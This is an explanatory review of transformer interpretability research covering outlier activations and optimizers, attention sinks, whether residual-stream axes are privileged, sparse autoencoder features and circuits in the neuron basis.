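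Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In most of their Muon models, they trained the embeddings with Adam because this was faster. They also tried changing the architecture by using a single gain in each normalization layer and adding a trainable matrix next to each of the embedding and unembedding matrices. These extra matrices can spread large values over many coordinates.

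| Main optimizer | Optimizer for embeddings | Single gain | Extra matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | No | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | No | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | No | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |

Switching most of the weights to Muon made little difference. Using Muon for the embeddings too helped a lot more, but kurtosis was still very high, at 361. The outliers disappeared only when Park and colleagues combined Muon with both changes, and didn't return when they trained that version on a trillion tokens. They didn't try Adam with both changes, so we can't tell from their table how much Muon contributed to the final result.

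*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) also found mixed results when it compared Muon and Adam in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and practically the same on the other two.

The gains matter during training because they are separate parameters, one per coordinate, even though we can fold them into the next weight matrix of a trained model without changing what it computes. Adjusting a single gain can stretch the vector only along an axis, not along a diagonal. This is enough to make the axes special even if the optimizer treats all directions alike. Kaul and colleagues saw the same effect with OrthoAdam, where giving each coordinate its own gain raised the kurtosis from 3.0 to 381.

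Outliers can form without these gains, though. The model that Elhage and colleagues trained with Adam had no such gains and still developed outliers. Of the normalization methods that He and colleagues compared, the one that produced the highest kurtosis had no trainable parameters. But when they removed the usual normalization layers and adjusted the block to keep training stable, the peak kurtosis of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW stayed under 10. They concluded that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization before each layer and an optimizer that scales each coordinate separately.

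### Massive activations and attention sinks

Some of the largest values occur at only a few tokens, usually the first token of a text or a delimiter such as a full stop. Researchers call these values massive activations. They often occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention in many heads regardless of the tokens' meaning.

A likely reason for attention sinks is that softmax makes a head's attention proportions sum to one. A head that finds nothing relevant still has to attend somewhere, and the first token is the only one that every position can see. Kaul and colleagues' modified softmax, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

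exp(s_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(s_j))

If all the scores s_j are very negative, the head attends to almost nothing. Kaul and colleagues tested softmax-1 and OrthoAdam separately in two architectures with 130 million parameters. The table shows the average kurtosis across layers.

| Training setup | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
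| Ordinary softmax, Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Softmax-1, Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Softmax-1, OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone removed most of the outliers at later tokens but hardly affected those at the first token. Kaul and colleagues describe attention sinks and outliers as unrelated problems with separate solutions. The Llama 2 results don't fit this description well, because OrthoAdam had no effect there until the researchers also changed the softmax.

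Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise in trained Llama and Qwen models. They count each attention or MLP layer as a separate block, so Qwen3 8B has 72 blocks. Its massive activations appear at block 14 and remain in the residual stream until blocks 70 and 72 cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge in a single layer.

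The block that creates them is a gated MLP layer. For the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B, the layer's non-linearity leaves its input almost unchanged, so the layer multiplies two linear functions of the input together. At each outlier coordinate k, the output is approximately

λ_k (s · h)²

where h is the normalized input, s is a direction that all the outlier coordinates share, and λ_k is a large number. A token with a small component along s produces almost nothing, while a well-aligned token produces large values in all of these coordinates at once, in nearly fixed proportions.

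First tokens align with s because they can attend only to themselves. Each early attention layer therefore applies the same linear map to every first token's vector, and Sun and colleagues found that these maps turn the vector towards s.

Normalization then makes the affected tokens' inputs to the next layer nearly identical. For example, dividing the made-up stream vectors (3000, 2, −1) and (3000, −4, 5) by their lengths gives almost exactly (1, 0, 0) in both cases. The tokens therefore have nearly the same keys, and a head can learn to send unneeded attention to them.

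Sun and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models to test whether attention sinks need massive activations. In the ordinary model, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, was 46.0%. Adding an extra normalization after each block reduced the largest activation to 520 but barely changed the sink ratio, which was 44.7%. Replacing normalization with a bounded function applied to each coordinate reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61.0%. Park and colleagues also found that attention sinks persisted in their outlier-free model.

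It remains unclear why training produces massive activations if sinks can form without them. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations regulate gradients. During training, sink tokens receive strong gradients from the many positions that attend to them. Normalization divides a vector by its length, so the gradient passing back through it shrinks as the vector grows. A massive activation therefore reduces the gradient that reaches the residual stream. In support, an intervention that acted only on the gradients substantially suppressed massive activations while the sinks remained.

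These accounts explain why a very long vector at certain tokens might help a model, but not why the vector lies along a few axes. Apart from per-coordinate gains, the normalization would work just as well if the vector pointed diagonally. With OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, the kurtosis in GPT-2 was still 446. This is evidence against the idea that attention explains the length and Adam explains the alignment, because OrthoAdam should then have spread the first token's large values over many coordinates.

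### How well the Adam explanation holds up

Adam's separate scaling of each weight is a cause of outlier coordinates. The comparisons with SGD, OrthoAdam and SOAP all support this across different models and datasets. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) adds theoretical support from a simpler setting, a matrix written as a product UVᵀ. Rotating both factors together leaves the loss unchanged, and gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo respect this symmetry, while Adam and RMSProp do not.

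Adam alone no longer explains outliers. They survive under Muon and can return under OrthoAdam, and changes to normalization can largely prevent them even with AdamW. Some recent work still explains them by the optimizer alone. *S2D* (2026), for example, attributes their size to AdamW's preference for certain axes and treats the outliers as preventable.

It is also unclear whether Adam benefits from depending on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues found that rotating the stream during training did not hurt performance, but Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. These results may be compatible, because rotating the stream does not change the MLP neurons' axes, while rotating the parameter space can also mix the weights of different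 neurons.

### Two ways for a basis to be privileged

If the architecture privileges a basis, its axes are special whatever the weights are, and we can show this from the model's equations, as we did for MLP neurons. Training can also privilege a basis, but only for particular weights, so we have to measure the trained model to find out. Caples and Neuhaus trained two models with the same architecture, and only the one trained with Adam developed outlier coordinates.

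Outliers therefore don't refute the rotation argument. A trained model may depend on an outlier's direction, but that direction doesn't have to be a coordinate axis.

A large coordinate does not necessarily mean anything about the text. Sun and colleagues placed every token in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary at the start of a text, and 127,956 of the 128,256 tokens produced massive activations. Such a value can indicate that a token comes first, but it gives almost no information about which token it is.

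Kaul and colleagues go further and suggest that outlier coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature, since the same coordinates are large for every input. This doesn't follow, because a coordinate that is always near 20 could still be 19 in one kind of text and 21 in another, and later layers could use the difference.

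## Whether residual-stream coordinates carry meaning

The outlier coordinates of the residual stream stand out by their size. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether the ordinary coordinates, which are far more numerous, are more informative about a text than random directions. They used 12 language models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, from six families: GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Pythia and Mamba. Mamba is not a transformer and has no attention heads.

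### Matching axes under rotation

The method comes from a study of vision and hearing, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). For each sentence, de Varda and colleagues averaged the stream's activations over the tokens, which gave every coordinate one value per sentence. Using some of the sentences, they found the coordinate with the strongest positive or negative correlation with each target unit, such as a coordinate of another model. They then measured each matched pair's correlation on held-out sentences and averaged the results over the target units. The matching ignores how coordinates are numbered, so coordinate 12 in one model can match coordinate 500 in another, and several target units can share a match.

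Next they rotated the stream's axes at random and repeated the matching, averaging the score over ten rotations. A rotation preserves the distances between sentences, so if the original axes are arbitrary, the average should match the original score.

Suppose one coordinate tracks whether a sentence is about food, and another tracks, independently and equally strongly, whether it is in the past tense. A unit in a second model tracks only food, so its best match in the first model has a correlation of 1. If we rotate the first model's axes by 45 degrees, both coordinates become equal mixtures of food and tense, and the best correlation falls to 0.71. The drop can be much larger with more coordinates. In a stream of 768 independent coordinates with equal variance, a random rotation would typically reduce the best correlation from 1 to about 0.12.

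### Other models, brains and linguistic features

Between real models, rotation lowered the correlation only slightly. De Varda and colleagues used 627 sentences to compare Pythia-160M with the 11 other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a full rotation, so the shared variance fell from about 7% to 6%. Before rounding, the drop in correlation was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and the correlation fell for all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models had the highest correlation, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more alike overall without making their individual axes correspond much more closely.

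A rotated basis can score nearly as well as the native one if activations vary mainly along a few broad directions, because almost any axis then captures some of that variation. De Varda and colleagues saw an extreme case in the late layers of the largest GPT-2, where all the coordinates shared one such direction.

The second comparison used functional MRI scans of people reading the same sentences as its targets. These scans record changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers used voxels in the language network, a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that they located separately in each person. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (about 17%) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (about 27%) in another. All 12 models lost alignment in both experiments.

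These correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even in the selected voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.089 on average in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. The effect in the second experiment became marginal when de Varda and colleagues counted only positive correlations as matches, which they traced to the shared direction in the largest GPT-2.

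The third set of targets consists of five linguistic features. Three are labels for pairs of inputs, one well-formed and the other not. The Wug pairs use invented words with a right or wrong ending, the BLiMP pairs test 12 areas of grammar, and the category pairs contrast phrases like "caterpillars, and other insects" with "caterpillars, and other gems". The other two are people's ratings of 13,372 words, one for how strongly each word relates to each of six senses and the other for emotional qualities such as pleasantness.

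| Target | Average gain of native over randomly rotated axes | Models with a gain | Correlation after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wug word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| BLiMP grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

Within BLiMP, the gain ranged from 0.003 to 0.045. It tended to be larger for irregular forms and agreement, where the error shows in a word's form, than for purely structural rules such as those for quantifiers.

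De Varda and colleagues give separate results for eight targets at each of four depths. The effect was positive in all 32 cases and statistically significant in 28, so its direction is hard to dismiss as chance. However, the 12 models are not fully independent evidence, because four are sizes of GPT-2, three are sizes of Mamba, and every comparison between models includes Pythia-160M.

### How far the axes are from the best ones

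For the last column of the table, de Varda and colleagues started from the native axes and used gradient descent to search for the rotation that best aligned the stream with the target, then scored it on held-out data. The optimized rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin, though the margin was smaller for the brain data. With all the language voxels included, the random, native and optimized axes scored 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in the first experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second. In both experiments, the native score was about a third of the way from random to optimized.

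The large margins for linguistic features are less surprising than they look, because a rotation can turn any direction into an axis. For a single feature, the best rotation only has to align one axis with the direction a linear probe would find, so the optimized score mostly measures whether the feature is linearly represented.

De Varda and colleagues partly addressed this by fitting one rotation to all the feature tasks together. Its scores differed by at most 0.015 from those of rotations fitted separately. But the tasks have only 23 target dimensions in total, and the stream has at least several hundred, so one rotation can fit them all if their directions are close to perpendicular. The result shows that the features mostly lie off the native axes, but not that some other set of axes would suit everything else the model represents.

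De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical" because they do better than random axes but worse than the best ones. The label is accurate, but it would apply whether the native axes were 1% or 99% of the way from random to best. The sizes of the gaps matter more to a researcher deciding whether to study single coordinates, and they favour studying directions instead.

### Sparse readouts and the course of training

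A small gain in correlation could still matter if it made information easier to read. To examine this, de Varda and colleagues fitted a linear readout for each feature, a weighted sum of the coordinates that predicts the feature's value. They measured the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In every model, kurtosis was higher with the native axes than with randomly rotated ones.

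They suggest that such sparse readouts may limit interference, because two computations that use different coordinates are less likely to disturb each other, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this. The readouts also come from regressions they fitted themselves. The model's layers may read the same features in some other way, since a layer can use a direction that isn't aligned with an axis as easily as one that is.

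The preference for the native axes is mostly learned. De Varda and colleagues followed five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, through 29 checkpoints, each time comparing two models trained from different seeds. The average gap between native and rotated scores rose from 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, to 0.014 by the end. It grew most after about 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens, and was still growing at the last checkpoint, step 143,000.

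In all but the smallest model size, both the native and the rotated scores peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered. But in the two largest sizes, a similarity measure that ignores rotations kept rising. So two models can grow more similar in how they arrange sentences while their individual axes become harder to match one to one.

### Whether outliers could produce the gap

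A rotation mixes every coordinate, including the outliers, into every new axis. If one of 768 independent coordinates has 20 times the standard deviation of each of the others, it accounts for about a third of the variance of a typical rotated axis. This lowers that axis's correlation with anything unrelated to the outlier by about 19%. The measured drop between models was 8%, so a single outlier could produce the whole effect even if the other 767 axes were no better than random directions.

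De Varda and colleagues took two steps that reduce this risk. They left out the first token of each sentence, and the last one when it was punctuation or a special token, because massive activations there had inflated their results. They also rescaled every coordinate to the same variance. The order of steps in their supplement implies that they did this before rotating. Rescaling afterwards would have had no effect, because correlations don't depend on scale. With rescaling done first, a single outlier among 768 coordinates accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance of a typical rotated axis. Even 30 outliers that always rose and fell together would account for only about 4%, enough to lower correlations by roughly 2%.

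So large values contaminating the rotated axes probably don't explain the gap. But the outlier coordinates could still explain it if they are the only ones that recur across models. The score is an average over target units, so if 32 of 768 units each lost 0.5 under rotation and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be 0.021, the same as the measured one. The brain and feature results don't rule this out either, because many targets can match the same few coordinates. De Varda and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with the outlier coordinates removed. Until someone does, we can't tell whether their result describes the stream's axes in general or a small minority of them.

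### Axes that recur and axes that mean something

The three comparisons test different claims. An axis recurs if independently trained models have similar ones, whether or not anyone can say what it tracks. An axis has recognizable content if it lines up with a property that people have named, such as the pleasantness of a word, even if it does so in only one model. De Varda and colleagues separate these two claims carefully. The comparison between models tests recurrence, and the comparison with linguistic features tests content. The comparison with brain data is closer to a test of recurrence, since a voxel's response isn't labeled with the property it tracks.

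Neither claim implies that the axis has a single meaning. A coordinate might correlate at 0.5 with whether a sentence is about food, far better than a random direction would, while three quarters of its variance comes from something else. Polysemantic coordinates can therefore be privileged, as de Varda and colleagues explicitly say. For the same reason, their results don't justify labeling a coordinate with the feature it matches best.

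### Why vision and hearing look different

There is more evidence in vision that networks converge on the same axes. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, contrasted a "convergent basis" hypothesis with an "arbitrary basis" hypothesis, under which networks share the same geometry but not the same axes. They gradually rotated the activations of image classifiers and found that the original axes were aligned more than chance would predict across random seeds, architectures and training datasets. Khosla and colleagues then found consistent axes in the sensory systems of different people, and between those systems and networks trained on the same kind of input. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes in this work come much closer to the best rotation than they do in language models.

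Non-linearities are an obvious explanation for privileged axes in image networks. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that activation functions directly produce the privileged bases with which representations tend to align. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether the shared axes also help performance. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding them for having axes either similar or dissimilar to those of a reference network. For every layer they tried, the networks rewarded for similarity classified images more accurately. But their measure of similarity also depends on the geometry of the whole layer, so the dissimilar networks may have done worse because training pushed them away from a good geometry as well as from good axes.

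This explanation doesn't carry over directly to the residual stream, which has no non-linearity acting on its coordinates. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) predicted one person's brain responses to images from a model's activations, then tested how well the prediction held up with only the most useful coordinates. In some vision transformers, a few native coordinates did much better than the same number of randomly rotated ones, even though the layer outputs had no non-linearity. The effect varied between models with the same architecture but different training. They suggest the optimizer as a cause, although they didn't vary it.

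De Varda and colleagues propose combining the two explanations. If Adam's separate scaling of each weight leads a stream coordinate to receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons, the coordinate may respond to the same things as those neurons. The neurons do have privileged axes, so similar neurons could form in different models and make the coordinates similar too. Comparing the recurring coordinates with the neurons that write to them could test this, but nobody has yet done so.

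It is also unclear why language models should be further from the optimum than vision models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language requires more reuse, because the same activation has to support grammar, word meaning and reasoning at once. But the artificial networks in the vision work were convolutional, and such networks usually apply a non-linearity to each unit, so the comparison doesn't isolate language. Applying the same test to MLP neurons in language models would help separate the effects of language and architecture.

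### Directions special by function

A direction can also matter because of what it does in the model, wherever the axes happen to lie. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for directions that dispose a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

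where h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same or a later position. This matrix describes how a small change in the stream affects the final stream, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. The rows of W_U J_ℓ then give one direction per token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call these J-lens vectors.

In the made-up two-coordinate model, the unembedding row of "Obama" was (2, −1). Suppose that, on average, later layers preserve both coordinates and add half of the first to the second. The J-lens vector for "Obama" is then (1.5, −1). Raising the first coordinate by 1 at this layer raises the logit of "Obama" by 1.5. The direct effect is 2, but the later layers also raise the second coordinate by 0.5, which lowers the logit by 0.5.

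Multiplying an activation by W_U J_ℓ gives a score for every token. Rotating the stream changes neither these scores nor the logits. The J-lens vectors also can't all be coordinate axes, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions.

These directions affect the model's output by construction, but they also matter for reasoning that doesn't appear in the output. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex inferences. These directions also interact with more of the model's weights than others do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models studied in this work, adds in a summary that the directions are smaller in magnitude than other representations, which sets them apart from the outlier coordinates.

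Without an extension, the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. It needs activations from many prompts as well as the weights, because a direction's effect on the output depends on how later layers respond to it.

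## Neurons and learned features in MLP layers

The neurons of an MLP layer should be the easiest hidden coordinates in a transformer to interpret, since the architecture gives them a privileged basis. We also can't avoid interpreting them, because the non-linearity prevents us from bypassing them by multiplying weight matrices together.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Most of the neurons were hard to interpret despite their privileged basis. One, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests.

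### Why training cleaner neurons didn't work

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models with monosemantic neurons, meaning that each neuron responds to a single feature. In the most extreme versions, only one neuron in the layer could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

A polysemantic neuron, which responds to more than one feature, can give better predictions than a neuron that responds to only one. Suppose a layer has one neuron, which is either on or off, and every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D. Each feature determines the next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens,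 and its loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The result depends on the loss function. The network in this example is trained on cross-entropy, as language models are. A network trained on squared error doesn't necessarily do better with polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic, and instead analyzed the activations of an ordinary model using a second network trained on squared error.

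### The sparse autoencoder

The second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rests on the assumption that each activation vector x, here a list of 512 numbers, is roughly a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. For each feature i in the dictionary, the autoencoder computes an activation

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

and then rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

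Each d_i is a direction of length one. Training adjusts the directions, the encoder matrix W_e and the biases b_d and b_e to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

Each row of W_e detects one feature. A negative entry in b_e acts as a threshold that filters out weak interference, as the bias did in the toy networks. The vector b_d is a fixed starting point, so the features only have to account for how x differs from it.

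The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. When there are more features than neurons, many combinations of features can rebuild the same vector, and the second term, called the L1 penalty, is lowest for the combination with the smallest total activation. In the pentagon from the toy networks, for instance, the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The penalty for rebuilding that vector is 2λ with features 1 and 3 and 0.62λ with feature 2, so the autoencoder should use feature 2. This is usually correct if features are rarely active together, but it is wrong when features 1 and 3 were both active.

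The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise double d_i and halve f_i, which would halve the penalty without changing x̂. The penalty also makes activations too small. For a single feature of strength s, the loss (s − f)² + λf is lowest at f = s − λ/2.

More powerful algorithms for finding sparse sums exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features the transformer itself can't access. An autoencoder has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, so a layer of the model could plausibly extract the same features from the activations.

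The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and mostly analyzed one with 4,096 features. Some features stop activating during training, so they periodically reset these to match vectors that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated less than once in a million. The researchers excluded both groups from their analyses.

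### Comparing features with neurons

One of the learned features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. A researcher looking at single neurons would probably have missed this feature, because its direction has a sizeable component along at least 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

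The feature also makes tokens used in Arabic script more likely to come next. This is good evidence that the transformer uses the feature, because the autoencoder is trained only on the activations and not on their effect on the output.

Bricken and colleagues chose this example because it was easy to test. To find out whether typical features are as clear, one of them scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from each unit's full range of activations, since many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if we look only at their strongest activations. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't even guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12. The team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

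They also had Claude write an explanation of each unit and then use only that explanation to predict when the unit would be active. Claude's predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. When Claude used the same explanations to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. So features still do better than neurons without a human scorer, though many explanations of features predict their effects poorly.

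A dictionary of clear features can still miss much of what the layer does. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the original activations, 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading 79% as the share of the layer they understand, because each further percentage point may require many more features, and some of the existing features are not fully interpretable.

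### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries split features into finer ones. The dictionary with 512 features has one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three. One responds mostly to letters in base64 strings, another to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 features has many more base64 features.

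The split between letters and digits reflects how the tokenizer works. It would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to come before another digit. The digit feature therefore raises the logits of base64 tokens in general, but raises those of digit tokens much less. The third feature surprised the researchers, who had not expected the model to distinguish between kinds of base64.

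Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Features from a small dictionary can also merge in a larger one, so splitting doesn't produce a neat hierarchy.

They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, in which similar features have similar directions. A small dictionary would summarize each cluster of similar features with one broader feature. If this is right, a dictionary's size sets its level of detail, like the scale of a map, and the choice of size matters less than one might fear.

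But the splitting doesn't show that an ideal set of features exists, because it would also happen if the activations varied continuously and larger dictionaries just cut them into smaller pieces. Bricken and colleagues also looked for a single number to identify the best dictionary but found no satisfactory one. One candidate, the total information in the autoencoder and the data, didn't generally track how interpretable the features were.

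### A dictionary can be learned in any basis

Although Bricken and colleagues chose activations with a privileged basis, nothing in the autoencoder's loss depends on it. Suppose we rotate every activation from x to Rx. If we also change W_e to W_e Rᵀ, b_d to R b_d and each d_i to R d_i, every feature activation stays the same. The errors rotate without changing length, so the loss is the same too. (Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder with Adam, whose steps do depend on the axes, so the dictionary that training finds might still depend on them somewhat.)

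Researchers can therefore use the method where individual coordinates are arbitrary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which measures how consistent and specific circuits are, applies the method to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B.

The feature activations do have a privileged basis. ReLU acts on each of them separately, so, by the earlier argument for MLP neurons, we can only reorder them or multiply them by positive numbers. Fixing the length of each d_i rules out the multiplication. The L1 penalty also depends on the axes. For example, rotating feature activations of (1, 0) by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71) raises the penalty from λ to 1.41λ.

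An autoencoder turns activations with arbitrary coordinates into activations whose coordinates we can study one at a time. However, the autoencoder's architecture privileges these coordinates, and the transformer never computes them. They may not correspond to anything the transformer uses, which is why evidence about their effects on the output matters so much.

### Objections to learned features

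A common objection is that the L1 penalty can favour the wrong features. Suppose a general feature for Arabic script has direction a, and a specific one for the Arabic prefix "al-" adds a perpendicular direction b, so the activation at the prefix is a + b. Using both features incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature along a + b reconstructs the vector equally well with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore has a lower loss if the specific feature represents all of a + b and the general feature doesn't activate at the prefix, even though the prefix is in Arabic script.

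This is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues examine in *A is for Absorption* (2025). The Arabic feature in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary has a gap of this kind. It failed to activate on five examples of "al-", exactly where another Arabic feature was active. Bricken and colleagues treat the two as jointly representing the script, which is reasonable for the group as a whole. But using the main feature alone to detect Arabic would miss one of the language's most common prefixes.

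Critics also point out that dictionaries depend on the random seed, since autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn different dictionaries that rebuild the activations about equally well. One reply is that similar features often recur. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different seed, fitted a dictionary of 4,096 features to it, and looked for the closest match to each feature of the first dictionary. The median correlation between matched features' activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matched neurons.

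That is encouraging but not decisive, because each feature had eight times as many possible partners as each neuron, which makes a good match easier to find. Half of the features also had no partner with a correlation above 0.72. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the two transformers may have learned different features, or that the two dictionaries may have split the same features differently. Separating these explanations requires keeping the transformer fixed and changing only the autoencoder's seed.

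Even well-matched features can have quite different weights. The activations of the two models' Arabic features correlated at 0.91, but the features' effects on the logits correlated at only 0.23. Both features raised the logits of Arabic tokens, but their small effects on all the other tokens looked like noise, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to interference.

The most worrying objection is that autoencoders find plausible features even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their trained model. The autoencoder still found many features that responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Other features responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them. They concluded that training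 gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

We should expect some clear features in a random model, because different tokens enter it with different embeddings, and random layers don't erase the differences. This weakens any argument that relies only on when features activate. In a random model, the description "the word 'file'" would predict a single-token feature's activations very well, even though the model has learned nothing about files. Small dictionaries fitted to the trained model also contained many single-token features, which larger dictionaries split by context. Features' effects on the output are better evidence of learning, because nothing in a random model would lead a feature that responds to Arabic to make Arabic tokens more likely.

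Activations rebuilt from features are only approximate, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* writes each activation as the rebuilt vector plus an error e, calculated on the original input and then held fixed. This keeps the model's outputs on that input exactly the same, but e, which contains whatever the features missed, has no interpretation.

### The return to neurons

Neurons avoid several of these problems. They require no second network, leave no reconstruction error, and are the same whoever studies the model. Researchers usually reject them because a computation seems to involve too many neurons at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this impression came partly from comparing SAEs with the wrong coordinates.

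They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent". The model should continue the first with "are" and the second with "is". They gave each neuron the score

(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where v(x) and v(x′) are the neuron's activations on the two prompts and m is the difference between the logits of the two verbs. A neuron scores highly if it changes between the prompts and if m is sensitive to it. Their method, RelP, calculates the derivative in a version of the model that replaces each non-linear step with a linear one that gives the same result on that input.

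Arora and colleagues then kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and set all the others to their average values. Setting every neuron to its average changes m, and the circuit's faithfulness is the fraction of that change prevented by keeping the circuit intact. For example, if m is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron at its average and 4.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. They also set only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should remove the effect if the circuit is complete.

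About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which is about as few units as a circuit of SAE features needed. Most of the improvement over earlier results came from the choice of basis. Earlier comparisons had counted coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which is in the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. Using the hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE features with an older scoring method, but switching to RelP closed the gap.

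The SAEs in this comparison read the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, whereas the autoencoder in the 2023 study read the hidden neurons' activations. The results therefore show that neurons can match the SAEs commonly used for circuits, but they don't show whether a dictionary fitted to the neurons' activations would do better than the neurons themselves.

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say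 a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

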